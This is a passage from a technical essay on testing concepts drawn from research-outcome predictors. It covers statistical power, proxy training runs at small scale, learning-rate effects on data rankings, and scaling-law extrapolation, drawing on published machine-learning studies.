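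*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a teaching test on machine-learning experiments, although its explanations came from AI agents' written proposals and not from inside a network. A model forecast the effect of a planned change to a training procedure. It received a description of the experiment either alone, with an agent's explanation of why the change should matter, or with an explanation written for another experiment. Across 336 cases in three settings, the team could not confirm that the matching explanation improved the forecasts.

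On 72 experiments that predicted the toxicity of chemicals, the model's average forecast error was 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with the matching one and 0.0202 with the other. The explanations made the forecasts much more consistent, shrinking the gap between two forecasts of the same experiment by 64.5% with the matching explanation and 59.1% with the other. Someone who measured only this agreement would have concluded that the explanations worked.

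The comparison between the two explanations is weaker than it looks because the control explanation came from the same task and planned change, run with a different random seed, so it would often have been correct too. A control for an extracted concept needs to be a different claim.

Ning and colleagues also checked that their forecaster could use a good explanation when given one. On 40 artificial tasks, they gave it a true note about the hidden structure of the data, a false note or no note, and asked it to predict how much a certain change would improve accuracy. Its average error was 3.8 percentage points with the true note, 6.4 with no note and 8.2 with the false one. Teaching can therefore work when the lesson is true and informative, and any null result from a teaching test needs to be accompanied by a check like this.

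Giving a second model raw output from interpretability tools is less promising. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the team renamed two misleading variables. Sparse-autoencoder features did not improve the predictions over those made from the transcript alone, and neither did two other tools that read activations. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

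The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The task was to predict a model's behaviour rather than an experiment's result, but the same lesson applies. A learner needs the complete claim, including its direction, which a list of active features does not supply.

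A concept can pass some of the three tests and fail others.

| Influence | Prediction | Teaching | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The model relies on a mistaken rule |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The rule is true and useful, but does not explain the model's judgments |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The rule works, but the learner already knew it or could not apply the wording |
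| Fail | Fail | Pass | The lesson helped for some other reason, such as instructive examples |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The model uses the rule, and it holds for experiments like those tested |

The first row is still a useful result because it identifies proposals on which the predictor's forecasts are likely to be wrong. In the second row, researchers could still adopt the rule because the experiments support it, but they could no longer present it as an explanation of the model's taste. A failed influence test is less conclusive than a passed one, because the model may represent the same idea in several places, so that deleting it from one changes little.

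### Fixing the predictions before any run

A prediction that only uses words like "stricter" and "better" is too vague to fail. If a strict rule for removing text lowers a model's loss but also its test scores, a defender of the concept could choose whichever measure agreed with it. Researchers therefore have to choose the measure, the model size and the amount of training before they start. Because a strict rule leaves less text, they must also decide whether to train on it for fewer steps or repeat it more often. Which rule does better may depend on that choice.

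They then write down a predicted winner for every pair. The list for the invented concept might begin like this, with two simple baselines for comparison. The recipes in each pair differ only as stated.

| Text and the two rules | Concept | Longer description | Newer idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages: delete at 70% overlap, or at 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Computer code: delete near-copies, or exact copies only | Near-copies | Near-copies | Exact copies |
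| News: keep one copy of each story, or up to five | One | Five | One |
| Web pages: delete short pages, or keep them | No prediction | Delete | Keep |

The last row is a nearby negative because it concerns strict deletion but not duplicates. The sentence therefore gives no reason to expect either recipe to score higher. If the feature scores "delete short pages" much higher, it probably tracks strict filtering in general, and the sentence describes it too narrowly.

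Baselines are needed because a trivial rule can do better than chance. *PaperScorer* (2026) predicted whether papers would be accepted for publication from simple properties such as length, references and mathematical notation. Its predictions were correct for 61.1% of submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and 62.5% of papers in a second collection, and length contributed most in both. Acceptance is a different target from experimental success, but a concept that scored 61% could be relying on equally simple properties. Always picking the newer idea is a stronger baseline on published pairs, because the newer method usually wins.

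Another baseline is to predict an improvement every time. In one of the studies by Ning and colleagues, AI agents made 111 predictions about whether their own proposed change would help, and in 109 of them they predicted that it would. The agents were right 58.6% of the time, and this baseline would have been right 57.7% of the time.

Only pairs on which the concept and a baseline make different predictions can show which is more accurate. Exactly one of them is right on each such pair, so if the concept scores 50%, the two are equally accurate. Researchers who write their own pairs can make the descriptions equally long, which removes description length as a baseline. With published pairs, they have to look for ones where the concept and the length baseline disagree.

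The list also needs a rule for ties. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested a system that chooses which machine-learning programs to run. They discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.01 on a common scale, since random variation could have decided them. Such a threshold is reasonable if researchers choose it in advance, because choosing it afterwards would let them drop inconvenient losses.

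### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the concept is right about 60% of pairs. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if the true figure is 50%. The standard formula gives

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 200 pairs. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on how good the concept is. About 47 pairs are enough to tell 70% from 50%, but telling 55% from 50% takes nearly 800.

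These figures are correct only if every recorded winner is the true winner. If one result in ten is wrong, a concept that is right 60% of the time appears right 58% of the time, and the test needs about 305 pairs instead of 194.

The calculation also assumes a single concept, but an autoencoder supplies thousands. If we test 1,000 worthless concepts on the same 100 pairs, about 28 will score 60% or more by luck, and the best will score about 66%. With 16,000 features, the number in each autoencoder that McCoubrey and colleagues used, the best would score almost 70% if the features' scores were unrelated. The best-scoring concept therefore needs a final test on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

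Fresh pairs protect against a false success, but they don't help if the search has already missed a good concept. If one of the 1,000 concepts is right 60% of the time, it will probably score near 60% on the 100 pairs, and a worthless concept will score higher by chance. Researchers could instead test all 1,000 on one larger set of about 600 pairs, dividing the 5% risk of a false success among them. If they first use the influence test to cut the list to ten, the same correction requires about 330 pairs. The influence test is a good filter because it uses no experimental results, so every pair stays fresh.

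Some methods are less strict than dividing the risk equally. Carlson's procedure tests about 10,000 concepts at once and limits the chance of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits the expected share of false features among those selected. Both methods guard against selecting features by chance, but they don't show that a selected feature influences the model.

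Counting pairs also overstates the evidence when the pairs overlap. Twenty recipes make 190 possible pairs, which is almost enough by the formula. But each recipe appears in 19 of them, so one lucky training run can shift 19 results together. The simplest remedy is to use each recipe in only one pair, which leaves ten pairs.

Pairs can be related without sharing a recipe, for example by coming from the same paper or using the same collection of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides formulas for analysing tests of language models, including tests whose questions come in related groups. Miller's employer, Anthropic, reports that allowing for such groups can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. If the standard error triples, researchers need nine times as many pairs, or about 1,750 instead of 194. The increase is smaller if each paper supplies five pairs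 and their results have a correlation of 0.2. The number then rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 350.

Few independent pairs are available for testing a narrow concept. A concept would have to apply to about one in eight of the 1,585 test pairs from Wen and colleagues to supply 194, and very few of the 1,585 are likely to compare rules for removing duplicates. Researchers testing the invented concept would have to train most of the models themselves, on many different collections of text, so that the peculiarities of one collection could not determine the result.

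## Testing the predictions with cheap training runs at one size

The simplest proxy experiment is to train a small model on each option, keep everything else the same, and use the ranking of the results to predict the ranking for a large model. For the invented concept about duplicate text, researchers would prepare a strict and a loose version of each text collection, train a small model on each version, and count how often the concept predicted the winner. To find out how often the winner in a small model also wins in a large one, researchers have to train models of both sizes on many options.

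### How often a small model picks the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared 25 data recipes, or ways of preparing a language model's training text. Some recipes are well-known collections of web pages. Others leave out an ingredient such as computer code, keep only the pages that a quality filter rates highest, or mix two collections. For each recipe, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per size. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the data. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

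The models with 1 billion parameters were the targets. The team scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and for each pair of recipes the true winner was the one with the higher average accuracy over its three target runs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that smaller models put in the same order:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ(A) − ŷ(B)) = sign(y(A) − y(B))].

P is the set of all pairs of recipes, ŷ is a recipe's score in the small model, and y is its average score at the target size. The term 1[…] is 1 when the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

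Ranking the recipes with models of 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, or roughly 240 of the 300 pairs ranked correctly. Each of these runs takes about 2% of the compute of a target run, so training one small model on each of the 25 recipes takes about half the compute of a single target run. Decision accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and none of the eight scaling-law methods tested gave better decisions for the same compute.

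Some of the 60 or so wrong pairs are probably due to noise in the target-size results rather than errors in the small models' predictions. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy at the target size could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds. In that worst case, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a one-point gap on a benchmark isn't enough to tell which recipe is better. The average over ten benchmarks should be steadier than any one of them. But decision accuracy gives near ties the same weight as large gaps, even though both the small models' predictions and the recorded winners are least reliable for near ties.

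If the small-scale runs give the wrong winner in one pair in five, at random, a concept that correctly predicts 60% of winners at the target size will match only 56% of the small-scale results. By the formula used earlier, detecting 56% accuracy takes about 540 pairs, instead of the 194 needed for 60%.

The 80% is also an average over many kinds of change, so the figure for the duplicate-text concept could be higher or lower. The recipes handle duplicates differently, but none is simply a stricter version of another in that respect.

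### How small the model can be

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested larger gaps in compute. They trained small models and large models with 760 million parameters on ten text distributions, then compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, generally rose and fell with those of the large models across the ten distributions.

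The smallest models had 40 million parameters, 19 times fewer than the large ones, but used about 370 times less compute because they were also trained on less text. The correlation stayed high on four test sets and weakened on two sets of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. It is hard to tell how serious the failure was, because Khaddaj and colleagues write in the main text that models this small tend to predict large ones poorly, but in an appendix they call the correlation very strong and only slightly weaker on some tasks. A compute ratio of 370 is therefore better read as the point where predictions become unreliable on some tasks than as a limit for the whole method.

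The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of distributions. One consisted of Wikipedia articles, another of scientific papers, and a third of the examples that a selection method had rated most harmful. Options this different will come out in much the same order at almost any model size. Results from a small model can reflect these large differences well and still give the wrong order for a close pair, such as the strict and loose versions of one collection, which share most of their text.

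In a finer-grained task from the same study, the team used small proxy models to choose which examples a large model should train on. The chosen data beat random data at every proxy size, but the benefit began to fall once the proxy's compute dropped to about a quarter of the large model's. The correlations weakened only at a far larger gap in compute.

### Which score to compare

The compute needed for a good decision depends heavily on the benchmark. In DataDecide, small models were enough to predict the winner on ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions noticeably better than guessing came from partly trained models of the target size. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, gave little information below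 a certain amount of compute and became steadily more useful above it.

A benchmark can separate two recipes only if their scores differ by more than the random variation in each. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over the last few checkpoints of its training. Both are divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither quantity predicted it well alone. A tester can compute this ratio using only small runs and drop the benchmarks where it is low.

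Changing how the benchmark is scored can help as much as changing the benchmark. Accuracy gives credit for a question only when the correct answer gets the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5, and better data would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3. Accuracy wouldn't change, but the average probability of the correct answer would show the improvement.

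When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models with this average, decision accuracy passed 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and two tests of writing code. This took only 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly the amount used to train their model with 10 million parameters. The small models' accuracy on the code tests had been nearly useless for choosing data, but their probabilities predicted which data would give higher accuracy at the target size, which was the result the team cared about. Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar pattern with losses. On HellaSwag, small models that answered no better than chance still had losses that closely tracked those of the large models. A small model can therefore provide evidence about a benchmark it cannot yet solve, although abilities that appear only in larger models are harder to predict.

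Probabilities have drawbacks too. On two mathematics benchmarks, they did not help to predict accuracy. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when the team also scored the target models by probability, but people want a large model to solve mathematics problems, not just assign higher probability to the solutions. Accuracy also tended to become the better guide close to the target size. Once compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, adding more sometimes made decisions based on probabilities worse.

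The sum of the probabilities of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted the winners about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this sum may reflect a model's exposure to a subject. If so, the strict version of a collection could win only because it kept more text resembling the questions. Testers can partly guard against this by using benchmarks on several subjects and by checking that the right answers gain more probability than the wrong ones.

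### A learning rate that decides the winner

A training run also needs a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Magnusson and colleagues chose it by model size, so all recipes at a given size used the same rate. This seems to make the comparison fair, since the recipes then differ only in their data.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it is not. In AI companies, one team often chooses the data and another then tunes the training settings to suit it. What matters in the end is how well each dataset does with its own best settings:

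best dataset = the D that minimises [the lowest validation loss reachable on D over all allowed settings].

Validation loss is the loss on unseen text. Small runs with one fixed learning rate can give an unfair comparison of validation loss between datasets if the rate suits one dataset better than another.

The first example from Wang and colleagues is very close to the invented concept. They took DCLM, a large collection of filtered web text, and made a version with a stricter rule against repetition. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on each version at two similar learning rates, both near the best values, and repeated every run with three seeds. At the lower rate, the original DCLM had the better validation loss and the better average on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version was better on both. They think smaller learning rates work better on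 text with more repetition.

A researcher testing the claim that "stricter removal of duplicate text makes better training data" would have refuted it at one ordinary learning rate and confirmed it at the other. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not have exposed the problem, because that averages out random variation but not the effect of the learning rate. Choosing the rate in advance stops researchers from picking the result they prefer, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice.

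The filter that Wang and colleagues tightened doesn't exactly match the invented concept. It removes pages with too much repeated text, while the concept mostly concerns pages that duplicate other pages. The original DCLM filter drops a page if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters, and the stricter version lowers the limit to 8%. Near-copies of whole pages may not show the same reversal, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to repetition within a page.

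There is also no neutral learning rate that everyone could agree on. Wang and colleagues treat 0.0003 as standard for their model with 125 million parameters. Magnusson and colleagues used 0.0042, fourteen times as high, for their models with 150 million. Other settings differed too, so both choices may be reasonable. But a concept could pass in one laboratory and fail in the other.

The problem also appeared with larger models, when Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on six mixtures of web text that a filter had rated by similarity to Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture with 70% higher-rated text seemed best. When they tuned the learning rate for each mixture, a half-and-half mixture was best, and the 70% mixture had a validation loss more than 0.05 higher.

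DataDecide's small and large models both used rates that did not depend on the recipe, so the 80% agreement between sizes may be partly because the same datasets suited those rates at both sizes. The figure measures how often small runs predict large runs under fixed settings, not how often they identify the recipe that would perform best after tuning.

### Why a very small learning rate gives a steadier order

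Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at a single update. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the training data, which points in the direction that raises that loss fastest, and let *u* be the same for the validation loss. An update moves the weights by −η*g*, where η is the learning rate. The validation loss then changes by approximately

−η(*u*·*g*) + ½η²(*g*ᵀH*g*),

where H describes how the slope of the validation loss changes as the weights move. The first term is first-order, meaning that it grows in proportion to η. It measures how far a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation text. The second-order term grows with the square of η and measures the effect of curvature, which can make a large step overshoot.

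As an invented example, suppose that a dataset's loose version has *u*·*g* = 1.0 and *g*ᵀH*g* = 12, and its strict version has *u*·*g* = 0.8 and *g*ᵀH*g* = 4. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0094 on the loose version and 0.0078 on the strict one, so the loose version wins. With η = 0.1, it falls by 0.04 on the loose version and 0.06 on the strict one, so the strict version wins. The order changes at η = 2 × (1.0 − 0.8)/(12 − 4) = 0.05, and below that value the version with the larger first-order term wins.

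The remedy is therefore to train the small models with a learning rate so low that the second-order term hardly matters. Wang and colleagues recommend rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, one or two orders of magnitude lower than usual. Learning at such a rate would be far too slow to train a good model, but the small models are only needed to rank the datasets correctly.

The researchers tested this on 23 recipes, including mixtures of sources, established web collections, quality filters and four stricter versions of DCLM. For the target models, they tuned the learning rate, the batch size (how much text goes into each update) and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately for every recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. Recipes are ordered by validation loss, and the table gives the rank correlation between their order on the small models and their order on the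 tuned target models.

| Small models | Learning rate of small models | Target model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types, 70 to 125 million parameters | Standard (0.0003 or 0.001) | GPT2-Large, 774 million | Below 0.75 |
| The same three types | Below 0.0001 | GPT2-Large, 774 million | Above 0.92 |
| GPT2, 125 million parameters | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | Pythia-1B, 1 billion | Above 0.95 |

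Wang and colleagues give two rates for the last result, 10⁻⁵ in their introduction and 10⁻⁶ in the caption of their rankings plot. Both are in the recommended range, so the discrepancy matters little in practice.

A rank correlation can be roughly converted into a decision accuracy, the share of pairs put in the right order. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90%. The "modest" agreement that Wang and colleagues report at standard learning rates is thus close to what Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. The two teams used different recipes, scores and targets, but they roughly agree on how well ordinary small runs work. Using the low learning rate would still roughly halve the number of pairs in the wrong order, which is a large gain.

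Another measurement supports the explanation. The team added up the first-order term over the first 2,000 updates of the small models and ranked the datasets by the total. Even at higher learning rates, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target order, while the correlation for the small models' losses fell below 0.4. The gradients still contained information about the order that the losses no longer showed. Wang and colleagues also prove that a low enough learning rate preserves the order of datasets in a much simpler kind of model, a sufficiently wide network in which only the last layer learns. The proof does not cover language models, so the evidence for the remedy is mainly experimental.

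Those experiments provide little evidence about duplicates. The 23 recipes make 253 pairs, and only ten of these compare DCLM with one of its stricter versions or two stricter versions with each other. All ten could be in the wrong order without lowering the overall correlation much. The analysis of a single update also implies that two datasets with nearly equal first-order terms need an even lower learning rate than the others. A strict and a loose version of the same text are likely to have nearly equal terms, and rounding errors limit how low the rate can go.

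A low learning rate could also hide the effect the concept describes. A model trained at a hundredth of the usual rate learns little even from its first reading of a page, so the waste of rereading it may be too small to see. Testers could check this conjecture by inserting a known number of copies into clean text and seeing whether the damage that appears in ordinary runs also appears in low-rate runs.

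### Settings for a test of one concept

Tuning each version separately is the most direct solution to the learning-rate problem. For the duplicate-text concept, testers could train the strict and loose versions of each collection at the same three or more learning rates and compare the best result from each. Both versions need the same number of runs, because the best of several noisy runs looks better than a single run. If the best result is at the highest or lowest rate tried, the range was too narrow. Runs at a low learning rate take much less compute than a full search and can serve as a second test. If the two methods give different results for many pairs, the result depends on the training settings, and testers should not report the concept as confirmed.

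Testers can use the low learning rate only for some concepts. All three studies here that compare small and large models varied only the training data. If a concept is about optimizers or learning-rate schedules, lowering the learning rate changes the settings being tested, so testers would have to tune each option instead. They would also have no published decision accuracy to start from.

For models far below the target size, sensible default metrics are the average probability of the correct answer and the validation loss on several kinds of text. Which dataset does best can depend on the validation text. In the experiment on text that resembled Wikipedia, the half-and-half mixture did best partly because the validation text came from many sources and only a small part of it was from Wikipedia. A dataset with more encyclopedic text might have done best on an encyclopedic test.

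The number of seeds depends on whether testers want to judge one pair or the concept. Suppose two versions truly differ by one point of accuracy and each run has a standard deviation of 2 points. One run of each version gives the right order 64% of the time, and three runs of each give it 73% of the time, so repeats are worthwhile if a single comparison has to be right. But to establish that a concept is right on 60% of such pairs, with the same error rates as before, testers need about 5,100 runs if they train each version once and about 5,600 if they train each three times. They therefore do slightly better by using the runs on new collections of text instead of repeats. Both totals are large, which is a strong reason to use a less noisy metric than accuracy.

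Testers still need some repeats to learn how large the noise is and to set the threshold for a tie. Heineman and colleagues found a way to estimate the noise with less compute, using the last checkpoints of a single run. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. Averaging several late checkpoints also improved predictions, but it cannot remove a difference that lasts through the whole run. Wang and colleagues found so little variation between seeds at very low learning rates that they consider one run enough.

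The choice of model size depends partly on compute. Testing 200 pairs with one run per version at 150 million parameters takes 400 runs, or about as much compute as training eight of the 1-billion-parameter models in DataDecide. Trying three learning rates for each version raises this to about 24 of those models. Larger models would give higher decision accuracy, but a rise from 80% to 90% only reduces the number of pairs needed from about 540 to 305. Larger models are therefore worth using only if each run takes less than about 1.8 times as much compute, and in DataDecide an improvement of that size took far more.

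That calculation favours many small runs over a few larger ones, but it holds only if the errors are random across pairs. The errors may not be random when all the pairs test a single concept, because every pair makes the same kind of change. For example, if strict deduplication helps small models but not large ones, nearly every small run will give the same wrong answer, and adding pairs will only make the testers more confident in it. They should therefore train some of the pairs at one or more larger sizes and check whether the predicted winner's advantage shrinks.

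## Extrapolating from several small runs to a large one

Testers who train each option at several sizes can check whether the winner's lead shrinks as size increases. They can also fit a curve to each option's results, extend both curves to the size of the target experiment, and predict which option will win there. Such a curve is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to compute, model size or data.

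### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

A common formula is

L = E + A/C^α,

where L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A is the excess over E when C is 1, and the exponent α determines how quickly that excess falls. If α is 0.10, ten times as much compute cuts the excess by 21%.

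Researchers usually estimate compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model is trained on. The same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, so the points on a curve are comparable only if testers divide compute between parameters and tokens in the same way at every size. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter throughout and fitted the curve only to finished runs. Engineers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so a long run stopped halfway is not equivalent to a shorter run that was meant to end there.

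If the goal is a benchmark score, a second formula converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

When k is negative, this is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near b, the accuracy expected from guessing, while the loss is high. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs steeply around L₀ and then levels off near a + b. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part.

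The second step can't change the predicted winner if both options share one S-curve from loss to accuracy, because the option with the lower loss then always has the higher score. Data recipes may well need separate curves, since one recipe can contain more text that resembles the benchmark's questions.

### Two curves that cross

The reason to fit curves at all is that the better option in small runs may not be the better one in large runs. In an invented example, C is measured in units of the smallest run, and the two options follow

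X: L = 1.80 + 1.00·C^−0.10
Y: L = 1.80 + 1.05·C^−0.12.

| Compute | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Leader | Compute the other option needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8000 | 2.8500 | X by 0.050 | 1.50 times as much |
| 3.16 | 2.6913 | 2.7145 | X by 0.023 | 1.24 times |
| 10 | 2.5943 | 2.5965 | X by 0.002 | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 2.4310 | 2.4042 | Y by 0.027 | 1.54 times |
| 1,000 | 2.3012 | 2.2583 | Y by 0.043 | 2.44 times |

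The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.05, near C = 11.5. If testers' runs are limited to 10 units, X has the lower loss at every size they try, even though it does worse in runs beyond the crossing.

X's lead shrinks as the runs get larger, but that alone does not show that the curves will cross. All such curves flatten, so the distance between them narrows even if they never meet. If Y had the same exponent as X, X's lead would fall from 0.050 at C = 1 to 0.025 at C = 1,000 and never disappear. The compute multiple in the last column of the table is more informative. With equal exponents, Y would need 1.63 times as much compute to match X at every size, so the fall in this multiple from 1.50 to 1.02 suggests that the curves will cross.

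Predicting the winner at C = 1,000 requires a longer extrapolation, which amplifies seed noise. Suppose losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002, and testers train each option once at 1, 3.16 and 10 units, then fit E, A and α separately for each option. With three runs and three constants, each curve fits its runs exactly, so the noise isn't averaged out. Each predicted loss at C = 1,000 then has a standard deviation of about 0.04, roughly twenty times the original noise and as large as the true difference between the options. The fits would correctly pick Y only about three-quarters of the time.

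Most of that error comes from not knowing E. If testers knew its value, the same six runs would identify Y almost every time. In this example, even a wrong value is good enough if it is used for both options, since extrapolating from the noise-free losses with E set to 1.70 or 1.90 still favors Y. Assuming a shared E is reasonable for two training methods tested on the same text, because E depends mostly on the text. The assumption is riskier for two data recipes, since a model trained on unsuitable text might never reach the same floor.

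### Why curves did not beat a single size

As mentioned earlier, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting the curves, and none beat a single-size ranking for the same compute, even though such a ranking cannot anticipate that one option will overtake another at a larger size. Some versions had fewer constants, some added fixed points for the lowest and highest possible performance, and one kind skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. They also varied which model sizes went into the fit.

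Noise is probably part of the explanation. In a ranking at one size, each run's error counts once, while extrapolating magnifies that error and converting loss to accuracy adds more. The fits also need runs at several sizes, and the same compute could go to one larger run instead. In the invented example, the three runs of each option use about 14.2 units of compute. A single run of each option with all 14.2 units would be past the crossing, with Y ahead by 0.003.

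There may also have been few crossings to find. The small models' decision accuracy was about 80%, so only about a fifth of pairs could have changed order. Magnusson and colleagues conclude that relatively little crossing occurs, but they also report that the trends they observed cross frequently and that real crossings are difficult to tell from noise in the evaluations. If both are right, many of the crossings in their curves were noise.

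The result applies to simple fitting methods, to changes in data, and to small models that use about one-fiftieth of the compute of their targets. A small difference in exponents has little effect over a factor of 50 in compute but can have a large effect over a factor of a million. The strongest evidence for such differences comes from changes to the network and the training method.

### Gains that grow with compute

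A scale-dependent gain is an improvement whose size, or even sign, changes with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains by comparing Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with the LSTMs they replaced. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each. With E set to 1.9 for both, the fitted exponent was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

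They express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the same quantity as in the last column of the table above. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a loss 3.4 above E, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above E.

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at around 10¹³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fits. Anyone who compared the two networks within the tested range would therefore have picked the right one, but would have badly underestimated how much the choice would matter at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute of notable 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, replacing LSTMs with an early style of Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

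That estimate extends the curves across several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to their exponents. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that all the innovations they counted between 2012 and 2023 gave a total gain of a factor of 3,360. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The fits look very precise, with an error of at most 0.001 on each exponent. But the team accepts that better-tuned LSTMs might improve faster with size, and this error doesn't include that possibility.

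Most of the other changes they tested behaved differently. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer lowered its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and they treat the refinements' gain as the same at every scale. Taken literally, even this difference would make the advantage grow by a factor of 1.8 over a million-fold increase in compute, so an exponent gap too small to take seriously in small runs can still matter at the target scale.

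Another of their cases is a rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI inferred from small runs in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded, in work known as Chinchilla, that the model and the training text should grow in equal proportion. Later studies traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the experiments.

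If the Chinchilla results are correct, the penalty for following the older rule, "spend extra compute mainly on a bigger model", grows with scale. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, it is close to zero at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², and about 7 at 10²³. If researchers had extracted this rule from an outcome predictor in 2021 and tested it at 10¹⁹ operations, they would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

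Neither case shows an option that clearly loses in small runs and later wins. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. When they trained small language models at two sizes, the compute-independent changes gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse, but the larger models with these changes matched the baseline.

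Testers with only the smaller models would have rejected the second group. But with the larger models the second group only matched the first, and two sizes are too few to extrapolate a trend. The claim that these methods do better at large scale relies on other published comparisons, which often differ in more than one respect.

It is also not always clear which group a method belongs to. Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each token, as compute-dependent. But Gundlach and colleagues assume, using a figure from the literature, that these networks save a factor of two at any scale.

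### Whether researchers find what they can afford to test

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress favoured large scales but suggest another reason for it. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were already scaling up. With less compute, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

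Cunningham and colleagues do not test this conjecture directly. If it is right, it adds to the concern that an outcome predictor may have learned rules that hold only for small models, because researchers with small budgets would mostly look for methods that suit small runs.

They also give an extreme model in which a small test produces a tie. In that model,

capability = min(quality of algorithms, compute) × compute.

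Improving an algorithm has no effect once its quality exceeds the available compute. Two algorithms with qualities of 100 and 1,000 would perform identically in every run with less than 100 units of compute, although the second is far better at 1,000 units. Real algorithms are unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but a tie in small runs is at least weak evidence of a tie in large ones.

### Gains that shrink in larger models

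The opposite pattern is more dangerous for testing concepts, because an idea that helps only small models will pass. Optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, may be an example. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard choice, with ten alternatives. (This is a different group from the one that tested forecasts of published ideas.) For models of the same size, they measured speedup as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative needs.

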